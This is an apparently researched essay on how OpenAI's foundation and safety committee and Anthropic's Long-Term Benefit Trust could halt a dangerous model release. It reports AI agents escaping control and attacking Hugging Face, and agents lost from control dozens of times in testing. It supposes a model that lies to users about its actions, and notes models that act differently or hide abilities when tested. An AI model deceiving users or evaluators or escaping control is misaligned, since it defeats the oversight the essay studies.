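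Halting one model would disrupt everyone much less than dismissing the chief executive. Employees would keep their boss and most of the value of their shares, and some might agree that the model was dangerous. But if the chief executive ignored the halt, the foundation might have to dismiss him, and would then face the same threat the board faced in 2023.

Helen Toner, another of the four directors, later said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. The directors had the power to stop the launch, but by her account they couldn't use it because they didn't know the launch was coming.

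### The agreements of October 2025

OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge it because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). After more than a year of review, both states agreed not to object to a different plan.

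That plan turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put this stake at $130 billion.

The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, according to the memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025), so it doesn't depend on the size of that stake. As long as the foundation holds these shares, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors and can also remove them. The foundation could sell most of its other shares and keep this power. It could also give the power up, because the memorandum leaves that decision to the foundation's board.

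On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) must consider only the mission. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the foundation, and a contract between the foundation and the PBC gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on these issues. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when the company's risk thresholds would allow the release.

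That last power matters because thresholds cover only the dangers somebody thought of in advance. Suppose OpenAI's rules require safeguards that block 95% of attempts to misuse a model for hacking, and a new model's safeguards block 96%, so it passes. But testers have noticed that the model lies to users about what it has done, and no threshold covers that. Management could launch the model without breaking OpenAI's rules, but the SSC could still stop it.

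The committee's earlier powers sounded more limited. It became independent of management in September 2024, when OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave it authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Not For Private Gain, which had fought the restructuring, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but still considered it contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

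### A release, step by step

The steps below use the model from the earlier examples that helps attackers break into hospital networks. The first three come from the stages OpenAI announced in November 2026, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes. The others come from OpenAI's April 2025 framework and the states' agreements.

1. Researchers train and test the model without live internet access. Monitors track everything it does, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before other employees can use it.
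2. OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether the monitors can catch unsafe actions. Employees then use it with access to the internet and to company systems. A second safety review follows before outsiders get access.
3. For public release, OpenAI runs more tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse.
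4. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends what safeguards the model needs.
5. The chief executive, or somebody he designates, approves or rejects the recommendation.
6. The SSC hears from management about the safety tests. It can let the release go ahead, require more safeguards or halt it.

It isn't clear whether the committee must approve every major model before launch or steps in only when it is worried. The term "approval right" suggests that it must approve each one, but the framework, which OpenAI wrote before the restructuring, mentions only "oversight". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has spoken of a "final review", so the committee apparently examines at least some models before release.

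Financial interests can influence this process before anyone reviews the finished model. Executives decide what to train and when to announce it as ordinary business decisions. By step 4, the company may have told customers to expect the hospital model in October. The leaders in the advisory group would know this, and they probably own shares.

The chief executive has even more room to consider revenue. As the California Attorney General words it, the rule that only the mission counts on safety issues applies to the PBC's board and members of the SSC, and doesn't mention executives. Altman sits on the board, so the rule binds him there, but he approves a release as chief executive. The board could impose the same rule on him in that role, and perhaps it has, but the agreements don't require it to.

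Commercial interests can also influence decisions again after the launch. Suppose the SSC approves the hospital model with strict filters. A month later, customers complain that the filters block harmless requests, and the sales team wants to loosen the filters. The directors are barred from considering the lost sales, and the SSC can refuse the change, only if OpenAI treats it as a safety issue rather than a product improvement.

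The foundation has money at stake too. Not For Private Gain values its shares at close to $200 billion. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper, ten times the minimum it planned to spend in the year from March 2026. The SSC's members may not consider shareholders' financial interests on safety issues, and the foundation is a shareholder. But a director could easily convince himself that $10 billion for curing diseases serves the mission. That argument is much harder to rule out than plain greed, and a guardian without shares would not be tempted by it.

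### Has the committee ever halted a model?

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony on May 12, 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models." Many other times, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for the answers had delayed the model. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

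Requesting a delay is different from stopping a release, and we don't know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what changed in the meantime. A committee that asks for two more weeks of testing and gets them is useful, but a delay that short costs the company little, about $300 million in sales for a model that earns $2 billion a quarter.

Managers may have given way without pushback because they knew the committee could stop the release, in which case its power works without being used. Or the committee may have asked only for things that management would accept anyway. We could tell which from the minutes of a meeting at which the two sides disagreed, but OpenAI hasn't published any.

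The closest thing to a halt came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company presented this as its own decision. The committee may have played a part, but there is no public account of it doing so. If management withheld the model on its own, that reflects well on management but doesn't show whether the foundation could have forced the decision.

### Overlapping boards

Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the only foundation director without a seat on the PBC's board when the restructuring took effect. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, argued in *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* that the overlap between the two boards greatly weakens the foundation's power to hire and fire. To replace the PBC's board, most of the foundation's directors would have to vote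 themselves off it.

The overlap also extends to the SSC. The other members OpenAI named in 2024 were Paul Nakasone, a retired general; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman. All three were on both boards after the restructuring. They might approve a budget that depends on the hospital model one day, and the next day have to set that budget aside while deciding whether to stop the model. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

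In July 2026 David Vélez and Robin Vince joined the boards of both the foundation and the PBC. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer to be profiled on OpenAI's website. California requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, but the PBC's compliance officer helps give it.

OpenAI's defenders can point out that Kolter may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and that he receives everything its directors regularly get, plus any further safety information they see. He has no vote there, but he doesn't need one to call a meeting of his own committee. He would still need support from its other members to act, unless the committee's rules let him act alone.

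In September 2026 the foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. He observes the PBC's board without a vote. His appointment came before the deadline for a second foundation-only director and fits the Delaware Department of Justice's request for two such directors in total. California's memorandum specifies a "current" director besides Kolter, which, read strictly, might exclude a newcomer. This seems minor, since an outsider with Christiano's expertise is probably more useful to the committee than an existing director who gave up a seat on the PBC's board.

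The presence of two people makes it much harder for management to hide a disagreement from the foundation, but they are still a small minority and can't outvote the directors who serve on both boards.

### What the committee gets to know

The SSC consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Under the agreements, the foundation could demand such help. The PBC must provide the staff and technology the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. At the Musk trial, however, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

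Without staff of its own, the committee sees mostly what management shows it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that management itself may know little. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to one of their tests on June 27 but advised that they did not need to stop it. On July 4 the AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. After the attack began, the company took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, so a committee that relied on its briefings could not have acted sooner.

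Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about the earlier warnings. The committee would have had the authority to respond, because it oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them. OpenAI has since asked the committee to oversee the investigation.

Outside testers could give the committee a second source of information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards on site. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The four teams would still help the committee a good deal if they could report to it without going through management.

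### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Employees are the committee's other source of information. OpenAI's 2024 update promised that the SSC would meet regularly with people from the safety and security teams. The dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, may have made such conversations harder.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It gave no details of what they had shared.

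The researchers deny misconduct. Korbak said the company told him it objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said talking to it was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' behaviour open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

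These accounts conflict over motive, but both could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an outside investigator can send them something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce that policy more eagerly against people who annoy it. To judge the case, an outsider would need the policy, the messages and some idea of how OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff who didn't work on safety.

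Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the three fired researchers addressed their letter to the SSC, among others, and warned in it that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is right, the committee will hear fewer warnings, whichever account of the dismissals is true, because employees will act on what they believe happened. The SSC could limit the damage by giving staff a way to contact it that management can't monitor.

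### State oversight and Musk's lawsuit

The attorneys general are supposed to notice if the foundation neglects its job. Senior PBC executives must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. The foundation must tell California in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority. California can't veto such a change under the memorandum, but the notice would give it time to go to court. The memorandum has no end date, and OpenAI can't leave it without the state's consent.

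In November 2026, California sued over the escaped models and named the foundation as a defendant alongside the PBC. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

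The same complaint suggests that state oversight has limits. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, which *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes as an accusation of stonewalling. No court has tested these claims yet. If they are true, quarterly meetings are unlikely to reveal much that OpenAI would prefer to keep quiet. A lawsuit is also far too slow to stop a launch. This one came four months after the attack, which is quick for a court case.

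Musk's lawsuit did less to clarify the foundation's duties than many people expected. Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, argued that Altman and others had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a business. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late. That finding decided the case without settling whether OpenAI had broken its promises, what the mission requires when a profitable model is dangerous, or whether a court would order the foundation to use its power if the SSC refused to. Kolter's testimony was more useful than the verdict for learning about releases.

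### A stock market listing

Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. The agreements would still apply. New shareholders could not elect directors unless the foundation approved shares with that right, so an investor who bought half the company on the stock market still couldn't replace the board to get a model released. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contract will both remain in force after the listing.

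If OpenAI listed its shares, the foundation and every employee with shares would see how a halt affected their wealth the same day, which would probably make it more painful. But a company that sells shares to the public has to warn buyers about serious risks, including a committee that can block its most important product. OpenAI would probably have to explain in its prospectus how the SSC's approval right works. The foundation could explain this now by publishing the contract.

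## Can Anthropic's trust stop a release?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no general power to veto a release. It elects directors, so to stop a model it usually has to persuade the board or change who sits on it. The trust can fill three of the seven seats as it likes. For the fourth, which would give it a majority, it needs the agreement of a board committee that includes a founder. If the committee refuses, the employees decide.

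### A shareholder with nothing to gain

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee wasn't due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round, it created a new class of stock, Class T, and gave all of it to the trust.

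Most trusts manage money or property for particular people. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which Delaware also allows, so its trustees pursue a goal instead, and that goal is the same as the company's. Anthropic explains that the trustees must use their powers to make sure the company responsibly strikes the balance expected of a public benefit corporation. That duty is different from putting safety first, so a trustee who opposed every profitable model would be neglecting part of the job.

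The public can't hold the trustees to this goal. The outside lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

The trust has five trustee positions. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search, and trustees now choose new colleagues by majority vote. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

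Only one of the original five trustees, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving when the company filed to list its shares. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other three trustees at the time were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined that month. The fifth position was empty.

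Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The change in membership supports his view. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, was one of Anthropic's first trustees, and none of the current four is known mainly for work on AI safety. They can get expert help, though, because their agreement with the company lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information.

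At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic argued that a young company works best with simple governance and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the board had seven seats by February 2026 and the trust had the right to elect four of them.

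The trust also receives advance notice of certain major decisions. Under the charter in force before the listing, these included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares, according to the blogger loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can also block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The published documents describe only advance notice. Trustees who hear about a decision early can ask directors to stop it, but notice does not give them the right to block it themselves.

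### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 left the trust's seats in place and gave the founders much more voting power, which is now almost completely separate from their financial stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company. Ordinary shares would therefore not have kept him and the other founders in control.

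| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
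| T (one share) | The trust | Election and removal of the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders vote their Class F share together. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A founder could give away 98% of his stock and still help decide how this controlling vote is cast. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally can't affect the outcome of any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

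Anthropic's suppliers gained no general votes from the listing either. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other companies bought only Class N stock in the private sale alongside the public offering. Zinner points out that suppliers also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, so they may have influence that their shares don't give them.

### Who fills the seven seats

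News reports differ on whether the trust elects four directors or three. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the Class T directors make up a majority of the board, which means four of seven. Ortutay counts three directors elected by the trust, three elected by the other shareholders, and a seventh whom the trust nominates but can't appoint or remove unless the board's nominating committee consents.

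Both counts describe the same board. All four seats belong to the trust's class of stock, but one is held by a "designated" director, who is subject to an extra check. According to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for that seat, or the removal of that director without an accusation of misconduct, and send the decision to the company's employees for a vote. Employees presumably vote through their Class E shares.

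The founders' 50.1% is enough to fill the three general seats. In late October, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the venture capitalist Yasmin Razavi held those seats. The trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell to three of its four seats, and the fourth was vacant.

The founders also have influence over the nominating committee. Stock exchanges normally want independent directors to choose board candidates, but Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", where one person or group holds most of the votes for directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee. Her seat lets her help check the trust's power.

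### The trustees object to a launch

Suppose Anthropic has the model from the earlier examples, which would earn $2 billion a quarter and helps inexperienced attackers break into hospital networks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved a general release three weeks from now. All the trustees think the safeguards are too weak. The board has no vacancies, and five directors support the release: the three elected by the general vote, the designated director and one of the three whom the trust chose freely.

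The trustees have several options. The times below are rough guesses, because nobody has ever tried most of these steps.

| Step | Who has to agree | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to approve a risk report, if the company's policy requires the trust's approval | The trustees | Days |
| Ask the board to halt the release | Four of the seven directors | Days |
| Replace a freely chosen director | The trustees | Days with a candidate ready, otherwise months |
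| Replace the designated director | The trustees, and either the nominating committee or the employees | Weeks or months |
| Order the chief executive to stop, or dismiss him | Four of the seven directors | Days, if the staff accept it |

The trustees should at least know about the launch, since Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to share the decision with the board and the trust. In some cases both must also approve the company's risk report. In those cases the trustees can refuse, which is the closest they come to a veto. But a risk report assesses danger and does not authorize a particular launch. The requirement is also part of a company policy that the board can change, so a majority of directors could remove it.

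Next the trustees go to the directors. Anthropic says the trust selects directors and advises the board and the company's leaders, so the trustees can try to persuade the directors but can't give them orders. Even the directors they elected must judge for themselves what is right for the company. Narasimhan and Liddell would be the obvious people to approach, because they make up the board's safety and risk committee. Suppose the trustees persuade nobody new, and the board votes five to two for the launch.

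The trust can now replace its own director who voted for the release. If the trustees make this decision by majority, as they do when they appoint trustees, three votes are enough. There is only one Class T share, so they don't need to consult thousands of shareholders. If the new director opposes the release, the board will still favour it by four votes to three.

Finding that director may take months. Jay Kreps, a technology executive, left one of the trust's seats in May 2026, and it was still empty in late October. The trust may have had good reasons to take this long, and it could move faster in an emergency, but an AI company can finish and launch a model in less than five months. A new director would also have to study the test results before voting.

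To stop the release, the trustees still need the designated director's seat. They propose to remove him because he supports the release. That isn't misconduct, so the committee can object, and its members, including Daniela Amodei, do so. The employees then decide. If they side with the trustees and accept a new director who opposes the release, the board can stop it by four votes to three. If they side with the committee, the release goes ahead.

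Many of those employees would lose money if a delay lowered the share price, though some joined the company because they were worried about AI. In 2023 OpenAI's staff overruled their board by threatening to resign. Anthropic's staff would have a more orderly way to use that power, a formal vote on one seat, but the trustees couldn't count on the staff to vote their way.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In this example they can, because keeping the trust out of the fourth seat denies it a majority of the board. But that is much easier than getting rid of the trust, and the powers described above don't let them remove its other three directors, choose its trustees or put their own candidate in the fourth seat.

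A vacancy also helps management. If the fourth seat were empty and the other directors split three to three, a motion to stop the launch would fail, and the launch would continue because the chief executive had already approved it. According to loops, the charter before the listing also let the chief executive break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

The trust probably can't take the matter to court as a shareholder. In a listed company, a shareholder needs $2 million worth of stock to sue over how directors balance profit and the public benefit, and the trust's single share gives it no claim on any of Anthropic's money.

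### Replacing a director is different from vetoing a release

A veto would hold the model back during a dispute, whereas replacing directors lets the release continue until the trustees have won. If the dispute takes ten weeks, the model will have been on sale for seven of them, and withdrawing it then would be too late to stop attackers who had already used it.

Replacing a director also removes him from every decision, not only the one in dispute, and a director who is wrong about one launch may be very good on computer security or the company's finances. Listed companies have to report a director's departure within four business days, so investors and competitors would soon know about the dispute. The trustees may therefore decide that stopping a release they dislike isn't worth a public fight. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a single model without removing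 anyone.

Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors". If the trustees disagree, he said, they have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and may not be able to remove a majority.

The power to choose directors has advantages over a veto. A board majority can dismiss the chief executive, tighten the safety policy or give the safety team more money, while a committee with a veto can only react to the models that management brings it. Directors who want to keep their seats also have a reason to listen to the trustees before any vote. And the trustees can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, while OpenAI's foundation could lose billions of dollars on paper by halting a model. But Anthropic's account of the trust doesn't extend that rule to the directors the trustees choose.

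The trust has little chance of stopping a launch planned for next month if management is determined to go ahead. It has a better chance of preventing a launch next year, because it can elect directors who will ask for stronger safeguards long before the model is finished.

Anthropic says it designed the trust for this slower role. In its founding statement, the company said it didn't expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, because it believed safety and commercial success usually support each other. It wanted the trust to help with extreme events, for example by making sure leaders have reasons to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than prioritize being first to market.

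That division of work is sensible for most launches but less so for a dangerous one, because the launch date looks like an ordinary commercial decision until somebody recognises the danger. If the trustees recognise it three weeks before the launch, they need something faster than an election. Anthropic could give them a temporary veto, such as the power to delay any release for 60 days while the board hears their case. For a model that earns $2 billion a quarter, each 60-day delay would cost about $1.3 billion in sales.

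### What investors have agreed to

The prospectus opens with a letter from the founders describing how Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors" (quoted in Gadinis 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). The prospectus also discloses that the company must balance investors' interests against other people's, and that the trust's arrangements are meant to limit the trustees' exposure to the company's financial performance. Investors who buy shares after reading this will have trouble claiming that a later delay surprised them.

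Still, investors can't tell from a duty to balance how much profit the company would give up. Mowshowitz reads the filing as an attempt to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic won't slow development on its own. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will take the other steps only if other developers do the same.

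As Frazier noticed, the prospectus is much less clear about who decides whether to release a dangerous model. The safety policy covers this, but investors and trustees can't rely on a policy as they can on a charter.

Gadinis is fairly positive about the structure. He thinks the trust largely shields directors from market pressure, so they could put the public interest first and survive a fall in the share price. He also credits Anthropic with writing strict rules for itself and explaining decisions such as restricting Mythos Preview. His main worry is monitoring, because companies that discover a failure often hide it. Anthropic warns that its models have behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested, that it doesn't monitor every deployment, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

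This matters for the trust because the trustees depend on the company for most of what they know. In the example, they objected because the tests had revealed the danger. If the model had noticed it was being tested and hidden its abilities, the trustees would have had no reason to object, and more voting power wouldn't have helped them.

In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies unequal voting rights, discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it clearly costs money. Anthropic's structure protects that commitment well against investors, who can't outvote the founders or choose the trust's directors, but less well against the founders themselves. If the founders come to believe a risky launch is necessary, perhaps because a competitor is ahead, their special share will help them carry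 it out. The trust is supposed to guard against that too, but the founders can make it hard for the trust to get its fourth vote.

### Changing or ending the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and left several ways to change it. The lawyers who designed it described three in 2023:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
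- A large enough supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

The second option should have ended by February 2026, when the trust gained its right to four seats. The third, which Anthropic calls a "failsafe", is the source of the claim that investors can get rid of the trust. Anthropic confirmed that shareholders could use it to change the trust and its powers. It said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but didn't publish the percentage.

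The company's charter contained no such override when loops read it in October 2026. It allowed Anthropic to convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several other classes of stock. If the failsafe still existed, it was probably in the trust agreement, which wasn't public. A voting agreement between the trust and other parties was also secret, and loops thought it might restrict which directors the trust could appoint.

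The claim was therefore well founded before the listing, though outsiders couldn't tell how large a majority investors needed. Whether it still holds after the listing depends on which votes count. Suppose the trust agreement requires 80% of the general vote. Class A shareholders have only 49.9%, so they couldn't end the trust without the founders. The founders, with 50.1%, would need the support of about 60% of the Class A votes.

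If the agreement instead counted every share equally, including Class N, the founders' special share would be one among about 17 billion. Amazon and Google, which have no general votes, hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock. Together they could then block any change that needed 80%, which would give them a decisive say over whether the trust survived.

There is a reasonable case for having a failsafe. Jesse Fried, a law professor who has criticised this kind of guardian, told Fortune (2026) that the people protecting the mission of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's could do as they liked, whatever the damage to its owner, and were hard to remove. Trustees who choose their own successors might cause similar problems. But founders and ordinary investors who can use a failsafe together would be most tempted to do so when the trust was blocking something very profitable. Anthropic could address much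 of this worry by publishing the percentage required and stating which shares count towards it.

The filing provides for the possibility that the trust will no longer hold its special Class T stock. According to KSL, Anthropic wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. They would keep their duty to balance competing interests, but would answer to someone other than the trust.

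Without such a change, the trust should become stronger as the founders leave. Their Class F share disappears once their joint company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for outside investors to take over quickly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. Until then, trustees who want to stop a release will usually need the founders or their employees to agree.

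## Would other company structures restrain release better?

Some other arrangements would probably restrain releases better than the present ones, especially a rule that a model can't go on sale until a designated independent person or body agrees. Giving overseers more power over the whole company might also help, but they can do serious damage without achieving anything. Founder control lets founders pursue what they want, which may be caution or speed.

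### The Ben & Jerry's case

A mission guardian is a person or body that can override investors to protect a company's stated mission, usually with no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust both play this role, although the foundation does own shares. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, warn that guardians can harm investors and defeat their own mission at the same time. They know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

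When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let the company keep a separate board to protect the brand and its social mission. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and Unilever couldn't remove them. But Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled the company's finances and operations.

Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years. The board says Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected. In July 2021, the directors set out to end sales in the territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. They announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers because of where they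 live, so the licensee couldn't have stopped selling in the territories while continuing to sell in Israel.

Unilever suffered most of the backlash. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value within a very short period, though it also published disappointing results at about that time. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. It is harder to attribute all of the loss over that longer period to the ice cream dispute.

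In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit with the licensee by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories, so he no longer needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his licence. The directors had therefore helped make permanent the sales they wanted to stop. Fried and Reiter call this combination of harm to investors and to the mission "double trouble".

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025. Their new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a nine-year term limit that forced out the chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign the company's code of conduct. The former directors, who were supposed to be protected from removal, have gone to court over these changes but for now are off the board.

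Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. The directors put investors' money at risk, and Altman came back anyway. Some of the company's more safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies.

### Should investors be able to remove the guardians?

Critics usually say that guardians will do too little because a company that needs money will wear them down. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much. A company can pay a manager more for raising profits, but it can't easily measure and reward a benefit to humanity. Guardians therefore have no financial reason to do the job well, and nobody can dismiss them for doing it badly.

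Fried and Reiter favour a "kill switch", like Anthropic's failsafe, which lets a large majority of shareholders get rid of the guardians. Fried told Gioino that he would expect guardians to "back off" if investors strongly disliked their plans. Fried and Reiter expect any future company that installs guardians to include a kill switch.

Guardians who back down when investors strongly object will do so when holding back a model costs investors the most. Suppose shareholders with 80% of the votes can remove the guardians. If the guardians hold back a model and the share price falls by 0.1%, few shareholders will bother to organise a vote. If the price falls by 20%, many will. The guardians can therefore stop releases that investors hardly care about, but may lose their jobs if they stop one that investors value highly.

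Fried and Reiter answer that investors probably wouldn't use the switch if humanity were really in danger, or would fear the public reaction if they did. That is plausible when the danger threatens investors too, but less so for the model in the earlier examples that helps attackers break into hospitals, since most of the victims would be strangers to the shareholders. Investors may also honestly disagree about the danger, because nobody has yet seen the harm. Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch makes guardians less able to protect the public, and they don't claim to know whether society would be better off if OpenAI had one.

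The evidence for their view is also thin. It comes from three companies, and one of them, Anthropic, has had no public crisis. They say they don't know why. OpenAI is doubtful as a second example of failure, because the directors may have dismissed Altman over trust rather than safety. Fried has also been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

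Even the Ben & Jerry's case supports more than one remedy. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that the boycott fell outside the mission the directors were supposed to protect, which covered subjects such as sustainable farming and charity. That is a good argument for giving guardians a narrower job. Guardians who can only hold back a model that fails a safety test can't use that power to take a position on a foreign conflict.

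*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, offers the opposite reading of the case, in which the problem was the lack of any check on the parent company. Unilever could transfer the Israeli business to someone else because it controlled the assets. Both readings fit the facts, because the directors had enough power to start a dispute but too little to win it. Anthropic's trustees could end up in the same position if they replaced a director over a dangerous launch and still lost the board vote four to three.

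A compromise would let investors remove guardians but keep any halt the guardians had already ordered in force for 90 days. If a model brought in $2 billion a quarter, investors would risk about $2 billion in sales per dispute, and the guardians could stop the release under review even if investors removed them for it.

Foundations control some very successful companies without this kind of conflict, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey. Fried and Reiter explain that these foundations pay for their charitable work out of the company's profits, so they usually want what other shareholders want. The success of these companies is therefore little evidence that a foundation would turn down a profitable product to protect strangers.

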